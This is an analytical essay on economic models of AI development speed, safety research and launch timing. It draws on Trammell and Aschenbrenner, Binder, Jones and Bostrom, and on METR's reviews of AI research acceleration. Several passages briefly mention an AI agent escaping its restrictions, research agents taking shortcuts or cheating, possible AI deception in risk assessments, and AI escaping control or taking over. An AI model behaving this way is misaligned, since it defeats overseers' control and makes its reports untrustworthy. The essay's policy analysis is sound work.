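In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimizes total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk, and beyond it more consumption comes with more risk. According to passages that 2PM quotes, if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk. The risk-minimizing rate can therefore be finite,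 but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

In an invented example, the world has ten steps to take before it is safe. State risk is 1% a year. Transition risk is 0.25% a year times the square of the number of steps taken per year, so its ζ is 2.

| Steps a year | Years needed | Area from state risk | Area from transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 19.1% |
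| 1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 11.8% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 19.1% |

Two steps a year is the safest speed, so a world that takes one should speed up and a world that takes four should slow down. If state risk were only 0.01% a year, the safest speed would be one step every five years, and the ten steps would take 50 years. The safest speed could therefore be above zero and still much slower than the world's current speed. If ζ for the transition part were 1 or less, going faster would always reduce total risk, so there would be no safest speed.

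The 2025 result is more useful for judging AI than the earlier one because it turns a general case for speed into a question about how dangerous the present situation is and how much more dangerous each step becomes when developers rush. It also gives less support to people who want the fastest possible progress. 2PM nevertheless concludes from the paper that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". A ζ above 1 and a low state risk are enough to make slower progress safer, and neither assumption is unusual.

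### Why richer societies might be safer

None of this explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the explanation in wealth. Their second model has a planner who decides how much of its possible consumption society should give up for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. If *x* is the share that people still consume, the hazard is proportional to:

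*A*^α × *x*^β

More technology raises the hazard, and a smaller *x* lowers it. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption constant and put all further growth into safety.

Extra consumption is worth less to people who are already rich, and the number γ measures how quickly its value declines. While society is poor, the planner gives up no consumption to reduce the hazard, so the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption is worth less and the future that could be lost is more valuable, so the planner starts to give up consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists have described a similar rise and fall in pollution as countries grow richer, and call it an environmental Kuznets curve.

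The hazard falls fast enough for long-run survival only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, and the area under the hazard curve is still infinite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 in their simulation, in line with estimates from macroeconomics.

Their simulation starts in 1949 and puts the present at year 75. The hazard peaks around year 100, at a little under 0.2% a year, and in the long run falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Less than a tenth of the risk from now on comes before the peak. The sacrifices are also large, since in the long run technology grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%. A dangerous period that lasts for centuries is very different from an AI transition of a few years. For wealth to bring the risk down within a few years, the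 economy would have to grow much faster than 2% a year, and governments would have to turn the money into safety almost at once.

When policy responds like this, faster growth has two further benefits: it brings forward the years in which society is rich enough to be careful, and the prospect of a better future makes the planner more careful now. A permanent slowdown can remove any chance of long-run survival. With the simulation's parameter values, if technology grew as a fixed power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to be above five for humanity to have any chance of surviving in the long run.

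Policy also makes it more likely that acceleration lowers transition risk. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Until then the threshold is still 1, and in the simulation the planner doesn't start giving up consumption for about 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that their formula exaggerates the benefit for some kinds of safety work. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can cover many biological experiments at once, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

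The most helpful thing the planner does is accept less risk as the world gets richer, and a developer with a fixed tolerance doesn't do this. Neither does the company in Trammell's single-company model, in which safety work could make matters worse. Each addition to capability is worth as much to that company as the one before, so safety never becomes more attractive as capability grows. If developers' tolerances stay fixed, moving faster still reduces the time spent at each level, but greater wealth reduces the risk only if governments or customers force developers to be more careful.

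### The authors' caveats

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, and they do not oppose regulating risky technologies. They assume that the planner chooses the best policy, and acknowledge that under worse policy, speed could reduce risk less or increase it. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' actual response to existential risk is far from the best one.

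The assumption that everything speeds up together is especially doubtful for AI. A developer that builds stronger models sooner does not automatically speed up biosecurity, law or international agreements. If protection improves only as time passes, accelerating the dangerous technology can raise total risk, and in one example it makes catastrophe certain. According to *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the view that slower scaling allows more time to reduce harm is widespread among leading AI companies.

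Some popular accounts make the argument less carefully. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, ends by claiming that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Its example is developing AI safely in ten steps, and it argues that taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to risk. This argument is correct for state risk, but not for the risk that comes from taking the steps.

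### Whether the danger ends

Speed can lower total risk only if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils" that not all civilisations survive. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, stated this as a precise hypothesis, that risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. He argued that the hypothesis is probably false.

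Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which he thinks depends on this hypothesis. The claim works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. With a 20% risk per century, the chance of survival is 64% over two centuries but only 11% over ten. If the risk never falls, the expected future is only about four centuries long.

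Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports that Thorstad's later paper considers growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of other planets as reasons to expect safety. Thorstad thinks wealth is the best of these reasons, but makes three objections to Aschenbrenner's early model. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the most worrying risks seem to come from technology itself, such as the ability to make and distribute biological materials. It also assumes that more work on safety will be enough, which is unclear. Even if the model describes the best policy correctly, the world may not follow it.

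In a footnote to the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. This seems right for the first objection, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. The second objection still applies. The model assumes that β is larger than α, which guarantees that enough spending on safety can outpace the growing danger, and Thorstad doubts that it can. If β were no larger than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. A comment on the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* made a similar point about Aschenbrenner's older model, whose results seemed to depend mainly on safety research cutting risk quickly enough. The third objection is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own caveat about policy.

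Trammell and Aschenbrenner have another answer, which does not require proof that the danger will end. If it never ends, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely, and if it does end, acceleration makes catastrophe less likely. This argument works if all that matters is whether a catastrophe ever happens, but they acknowledge that acceleration can still make it happen sooner. A world that stopped at a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that accelerated to a permanent hazard of 1% a year would last about a century.

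Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every risk. Larks, a commenter on Harris's summary, objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to reduce every other risk to almost zero forever. If AI permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the expected length of the future would grow only from four centuries to nine. Wei Dai replied that an advanced civilisation could build defences against all known threats, and put the chance that some threat has no workable defence at perhaps 20%.

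## Whether safety work keeps pace with faster development

A feasible defence may still arrive too late. The acceleration formula assumes that defences speed up along with dangerous inventions. If defences instead arrive on their original schedule, faster development can raise the total risk.

### When protection follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of this kind in the 2024 version of their paper. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by *x*, a number that shrinks as protection improves. Protection depends only on the date, with *x* = (1 + *t*)⁻² after *t* years. Technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where a larger *k* means faster progress. They show that the area under the hazard curve is finite if *k* is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1, so enough acceleration removes any chance of long-run survival.

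To put numbers on this, suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year:

hazard = 0.05 × (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2)

For *k* below 1, the area is 0.05/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Risk in the first 10 years | Risk in the first 100 years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 10.1% | 16.9% | 39% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 20.6% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 20.7% | 59.5% | 100% |

Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 quadruples the total risk, but most of the difference appears after the first century. With *k* at 1, catastrophe is certain in the long run but takes about a million years to become more likely than not, compared with 62 years when *k* is 1.5. For an AI transition that lasts a decade or so, the ten-year column is a better guide than the last column.

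The example is extreme because technology only ever adds danger and all the protection comes from the calendar. In reality, some protection would probably speed up along with technology. Take *k* = 0.5 again, and let technology pass through the same levels twice as fast. Split protection into two factors, one that keeps its old dates and one that also moves twice as fast:

*x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2(1 − *s*)) × (1 + 2*t*)^(−2*s*)

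Here *s* is the share of protection that speeds up.

| Share of protection that speeds up | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1% |
| A quarter | 9.5% |
| Half | 7.6% |
| All | 4.9% |

Without the acceleration, the total risk is 9.5%, so doubling the speed lowers it only if more than a quarter of the protection keeps pace. In general, the break-even share is *k*/2, so the faster the danger grows, the more of the protection has to keep pace. At *k* = 0.9, that share would be 45%.

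If protection alone sped up, the total risk would fall to 4.0%, lower than in any row of the table. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

### How much AI research has sped up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

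The main evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

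METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but he points out that the public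 models alone could be consistent with it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the previous rate, and automated research is a plausible main cause. Doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, so effective compute that would ordinarily grow ninefold in a year would grow 81-fold. Anthropic notes that doubling research inputs need not double progress, so a survey in which staff report being twice as productive would not be enough to meet the threshold.

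On November 10, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

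Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab credited an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report used measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview. Both could be true if the effect appeared only in the newest models.

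Writing code is only one part of research. *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests how well AI models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed the experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this continues, the speed-up will extend beyond routine work. The tasks cover AI research in general, though, and *TasteVal* reports no separate figure for safety.

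### Protections that have to wait

AI speeds up only part of an outside review. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews and a lot of data analysis. The evaluators used AI mostly for the analysis. If the analysis would take four weeks of an eleven-week review and AI did it ten times as fast, the review would still take more than seven weeks, because interviews and negotiations over access would take as long as before.

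METR published its review of the July models on November 5, 16 weeks after the date it covered. At the doubled rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it once made in 32. An earlier review also took months. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, METR had concluded that something like this acceleration was happening.

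Reviews before a release are quicker but shallower. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Reviews may also be getting harder, because the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming more difficult to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

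Legislation takes the longest of all. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. By then, chatbots that barely existed in 2021 had hundreds of millions of users. AI can help officials draft a bill, but it does little to shorten elections, negotiations or the notice that companies get before a law applies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that several recent state laws require developers to publish their safety practices, but that progress is now so rapid that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

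Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies start disclosing how they use their computing power and let independent auditors verify it. If a legislature later decided to limit the pace of development, it could write the law sooner by building on a system that companies had already tested.

The software part of security may keep pace with faster development because AI models can now find serious flaws at large scale, although a hospital or power company still has to install each fix. Anthropic's policy also recommends protection against well-resourced attackers and against malicious employees with the highest level of access once AI can automate research. Meeting that standard probably means vetting staff, changing buildings and replacing hardware, and AI doesn't obviously make any of these much faster. There is little direct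 evidence on how long companies take to do this.

Institutions can learn quickly after a scare. When OpenAI's agent got past its restrictions on September 20, stopping the job took two and a half hours, and by November the company had a system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Institutions seem to learn more slowly without such a clear signal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. People who follow the subject full-time underestimated the acceleration, so governments and most companies are probably further behind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of designing its own successor could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

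### AI labour for safety research

Alignment research is the protection most likely to speed up with AI, because much of it is the same coding and experimentation as other AI research. But few people have published measurements of how much faster it has become. METR's headline figure covers capabilities. Anthropic planned to check how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped the check halfway through its assessment.

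Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that companies could report: how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates computing power. These would be useful, but none measures the speed of safety research. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 came a little closer to measuring it, with an open-ended research task and a benchmark of conceptual argument.

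Total risk depends on how much safety work gets done for each step in capability. Suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast. A step that took a year now takes six months, and in that time safety researchers do what used to take them about eight months. They therefore do 35% less safety work per step than before. If progress is proportional to effort, a company would have to increase its safety effort by about 54% to make up the difference.

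Companies may be able to expand safety work enough to keep pace with faster development. In an illustrative company that Larsen and Dean describe, research that advances capabilities uses 64% of computing power and other research uses 4%. Raising the 4% to a little over 6% would let safety work keep pace in this example and would hardly slow the rest of the company. The extra computing power would help much less if the shortage were of people who can tell good safety research from bad.

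*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a later paper by the economist whose model supplied the earlier monthly hazards, suggests that more safety research could greatly reduce risk. It models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the hazard later. If the company takes computing power from customers and uses most of it for safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. In both cases the area under the hazard curve falls by roughly half, without any delay in capabilities.

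Also taking computing power from capability research would give safety researchers more time before each advance, but it would lengthen exposure to risk at each level of capability. The best rule of this kind that Gan tested lowered the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point. This result depends on how well computing power turns into safety knowledge, which Gan had to assume.

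Supporters of speed can argue that the most useful safety work will happen late. Researchers today study models much weaker than the dangerous ones, and some of what they learn won't apply to those later models. Just before the most dangerous step, a company could have many thousands of AIs that are capable researchers, and a month of their work might be more useful than years of human work now. On this view, early safety research matters less than a company's willingness to assign those AIs to safety work when that time comes. But that is also when the company would give up the most by stopping capability research, because a lead over competitors would be more valuable than ever.

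AI may also not be good at the parts of safety research that matter most. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Some safety work is easy to check. An attack on a model's safeguards either succeeds or fails, and a tester can measure how often a monitor catches agents cheating. It is much harder to check an argument that a model will remain honest after it becomes capable enough to escape human control. If AI mainly speeds up the checkable work, companies could get better at fixing known failures while making little progress on whether such a model would stay honest. The TasteVal result is some evidence that AI can also choose what to investigate, but the researchers still needed a way to score the outcome.

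AI systems that do research may also be unreliable. A later test may catch a shortcut that an agent takes on a programming task, but a shortcut in a safety argument might go unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. In that case, it recommends treating the evidence as suspect, which means more checking by people or other systems and uses up some of the time saved.

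An older argument appears in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the post that introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft. One reader cited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that building an unsafe AI is easier to split among many workers than building a safe one. If so, a company running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher gains more on capabilities than on safety, since the copies can't work in parallel on steps that depend on one another. The reader also cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves more time for it. Someone replied that the outcome depends on the resources people actually spend on safety, and that a poorer, more reckless world might waste the extra years.

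A developer that accepts a fixed level of risk per release would use faster safety research to release models sooner. But lawmakers, outside reviewers and hospitals improving their defences have not sped up, so they would have to deal with more releases in the same number of months.

### Whether a pause leads to a larger jump

A pause in AI development seems the obvious remedy if protection needs time, but a common objection is that unused computing power, often called a compute overhang, would build up during the pause. Chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so the first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it.

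In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. If a company that usually trains one new model a year skips a year while computing power and algorithms improve as usual, its next model has 81 times the effective compute of its last. Counting each ninefold increase as one step, that is two steps instead of the usual one. If research on algorithms also stops for a year, the increase is 27-fold, or one and a half steps.

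Taking one double step after a pause, instead of two ordinary steps, adds risk only if risk grows faster than the size of the advance. If risk grows with the square of the size and an ordinary step carries a 0.5% risk, the double step carries 2%, compared with 1% for two ordinary steps. Safety work during the pause would have to cut the 2% by more than half for the pause to lower the total risk. The developer also loses the chance to learn from the smaller model.

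The company could still take the advance in two steps after the pause. This would preserve most of the benefit of the delay, as long as the company tested the first model properly before training the second. Competition makes this unlikely without a rule that every company has to follow, such as the agreed limits on capability that OpenAI's leaders have proposed.

Developers can also find spare computing power without a pause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company with enough money can therefore already make a sudden jump by renting more chips. But a developer outside a pause agreement could also find plenty of computing power to continue. The leading companies' share may grow substantially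 within a few years, which would leave less to rent.

Larsen and Dean would move computing power from capability research to other uses rather than leave it idle. In their illustrative company, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51% and that of other research from 4% to 11%. The idle share stays at 7%. The company continues to earn money and safety research nearly triples. But because the company keeps its chips, it could more than triple the computing power for capability research immediately if it ended the arrangement. Cutting off customers who had come to depend on the service would be costly, though not impossible.

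A halt that left chips idle might shrink the build-up in another way, because companies that could not use new chips would probably buy fewer. Moving the chips to customers instead keeps demand up, so the approach that is easiest on companies' finances does the least to slow the supply of hardware.

Better methods can accumulate, just as chips can. METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that a pause on large training runs alone could let much of the progress continue. Larsen and Dean would therefore count experiments on algorithms and data as capability research, along with any safety work that also makes models more capable.

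The line between safety and capability research is hard to draw. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but would also stop the company from using its remaining computing power for safety. Every exception for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety.

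Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the intelligence explosion, a rapid series of advances driven by AI improving itself, would come a year later if capability research were limited to 15% of computing power from January 2027. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over. They value the extra year mainly because it would give governments time to put a more lasting policy in place.

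## When waiting for safer AI lowers total risk

The extra year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain would give researchers time to make the next system safer, but it would also add a year of state risk. If most of the AI risk comes from one step, such as launching the first superintelligent system, we can work out how long to wait.

### Binder's rule

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimalist model of this choice. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard *r*, which is the yearly chance of extinction from wars, pandemics and anything else that a safe superintelligence would prevent. The launch itself causes extinction with probability *p*, and safety research reduces *p* at a rate λ (lambda). If the launch succeeds, the danger is over. For a launch after *t* years:

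survival = exp(−*rt*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. Another year of research reduces the launch risk by about λ*p*. The same year costs about *r*(1 − *p*), because a background catastrophe only makes a difference if the launch would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as the reduction is larger than the cost, and the two are equal when:

*p* = *r*/(*r* + λ)

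With *r* at 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure, and λ at 10% a year, the chance of survival is highest if the launch happens when its risk has fallen to about 1%. At a launch risk of 20%, another year of research removes nearly two percentage points of risk, while the wait adds less than a tenth of a point. Getting from 20% to 1% would take about 30 years.

The best level of risk at which to launch does not depend on how dangerous a launch would be today. A developer who launches at that level would therefore act just like one with a fixed risk tolerance per decision, and would use a one-off safety gain to launch earlier.

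### What happens when launch risk halves

Suppose a discovery halves the launch risk at every date. At a λ of 10%, ordinary research would have needed 6.9 years to do the same, so the best launch date moves 6.9 years earlier and the launch risk stays at 1%. The world avoids 6.9 years of background hazard, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7%. Keeping the original date would have lowered the launch risk to 0.5% and raised the chance of survival by only about 0.5%, so launching earlier is slightly better in this case.

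This changes if waiting is more dangerous for whoever decides on the launch than for humanity. A government that expects a nuclear attack, or a company that expects to lose its business, may estimate its own hazard at 1% a year. By the same rule, it will launch at a risk of 9%. The discovery again brings the launch forward by 6.9 years and leaves the launch risk unchanged, so humanity's chance of survival rises by about 0.7%. Keeping the original date would have raised that chance by about 5%.

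These percentages are relative gains, so 0.7% means the chance of survival is multiplied by 1.007. They hold only if the launch was at least 6.9 years away. If it was closer, the actor launches immediately, at a risk below its threshold, so some of the safety gain remains as lower risk. The table shows the absolute figures when a launch today would carry a 20% risk.

| Hazard the decision-maker uses | Safety gain | Years until launch | Launch risk | Humanity's chance of survival |
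|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | None | 30.1 | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.1% a year | Spent on an earlier launch | 23.1 | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 0.1% a year | Kept, same date | 30.1 | 0.5% | 96.6% |
| 1% a year | None | 7.9 | 9.1% | 90.2% |
| 1% a year | Spent on an earlier launch | 1.0 | 9.1% | 90.8% |
| 1% a year | Kept, same date | 7.9 | 4.5% | 94.7% |

In this model, the discovery never lowers humanity's chance of survival when there is a single decision-maker, but it can when there are two. Suppose an international body will take over all launch decisions in five years and will wait until the risk is 1%. Without the discovery, the body takes over before the self-interested actor is ready to launch, and the chance of survival is 96.1%. The discovery leads the actor to launch after one year, at a risk of 9.1%, which lowers the chance of survival to 90.8%.

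The best launch risk also depends on whether the safety gain is a one-off or a lasting increase in the speed of research. If λ doubles to 20%, each year of waiting lowers the launch risk by more, and the best risk at which to launch falls to 0.5%. A developer that kept its tolerance at 1% would launch more than three years too early, though this would lower the chance of survival by less than 0.2 percentage points.

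The model assumes that research can eventually remove all of the launch risk. If research could never remove the last 5 percentage points, it would be best to launch when the risk had fallen to about 5.9%. If research stopped making progress, launching would be optimal under the formula at any risk short of certain extinction, because the formula counts only long-run survival.

### Jones: how long to run a dangerous AI

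Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a situation with no safety progress and no background risk of extinction. The benefit of AI in this model is that consumption per person grows by 10% a year while it runs, but each year it also carries the same risk of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years to run it. After it stops, the risk is gone and people keep the higher standard of living forever.

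In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% in every future year. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of six times consumption, or 6%. The gain is larger, so the planner keeps running the AI until growing wealth makes a year of life worth ten times a year's consumption.

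How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. Jones says the annual risks are made up, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss from the first year is 12% and the gain is still 10%, so the planner never turns the AI on.

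A safety improvement that cuts the annual risk from 2% to 1% thus raises the total risk from zero to 4% or 33%. Putting smaller annual risks into Jones's formulas shows the effect of further improvements.

| Annual risk while the AI runs | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
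| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

With γ at 1, the total risk keeps rising towards 63%, the same risk that Trammell's single company accepts when *k* is zero. The 940 years is not realistic, since consumption would by then have grown beyond any physical limit. With γ at 2, the total rises and then falls, because the planner soon has little use for more wealth and stops long before the extra years cancel the safety gain. In both cases the planner thinks the trade is worthwhile, but someone who cares only about survival would not.

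Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the start, and gives the largest risk at which AI would still be worth using. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, that limit is about 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because the benefit from consumption is capped at those values of γ.

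Longer lives make much more difference. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits at 10% growth rise to 29% for a γ of 2 and 26.5% for a γ of 3. A lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction because both affect a person's chance of dying.

This treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people would disagree, and that taking their view could make the limits stricter. The paper also leaves out safety research. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay using AI until nobody can lower the risk any further, and to apply calculations like these only then. Binder's rule deals with that delay, and Jones's limits help decide whether to launch at all if a large risk remains after it.

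### Bostrom: the best date for people now alive

Bostrom also gives great weight to longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The 2026 paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. It does not work out which date would minimise existential risk. In a note at the start of the forum version, Bostrom says he left that analysis for future work that "might never get done".

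The paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that figure depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

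Waiting might be better than either option, so the 97% is not a recommendation to launch at that risk. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk over time. The table gives some of the delays that maximise the expected lifespan of people now alive.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
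| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, most people now alive would die before it achieved much.

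Binder's rule gives almost the same results with a different *r*. An average of 40 remaining years means a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the Stern Review's extinction risk. If safety research reduces launch risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is when that risk falls to about 19%, whereas minimising the risk of extinction would mean waiting until launch risk fell to about 0.9%. The next table compares the two launch dates for a launch risk that starts at 50%, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

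| Launch date | Launch risk | Expected years left for people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 910 | 81% |
| After 37.7 years | 0.9% | 565 | 95% |

No launch date is best for both humanity's survival and the people alive today. Waiting the extra 28 years raises humanity's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, but around 60% of the people alive today would die before the launch, compared with about 20% if the launch came after 9.4 years.

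Bostrom then drops the assumption that all future years count equally. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a launch risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year changes from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. The best launch time also differs between people. In the simple model, with risk falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live does best if the launch happens when the risk is about 48%. A medical breakthrough that lowered the death rate without superintelligence would lengthen the best delay. In one of Bostrom's later scenarios, with a launch risk of 80%, the best delay is 6.3 years at today's death rate but 18 years if the death rate falls to the level he expects from superintelligence.

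### Pausing early or late

Safety research may not progress steadily. Bostrom, like others who think the most useful safety work will happen late, expects moderate progress until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) and much faster progress for a short time afterward. In the scenarios, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If AGI were available now with a launch risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, the combined length of the two faster phases.

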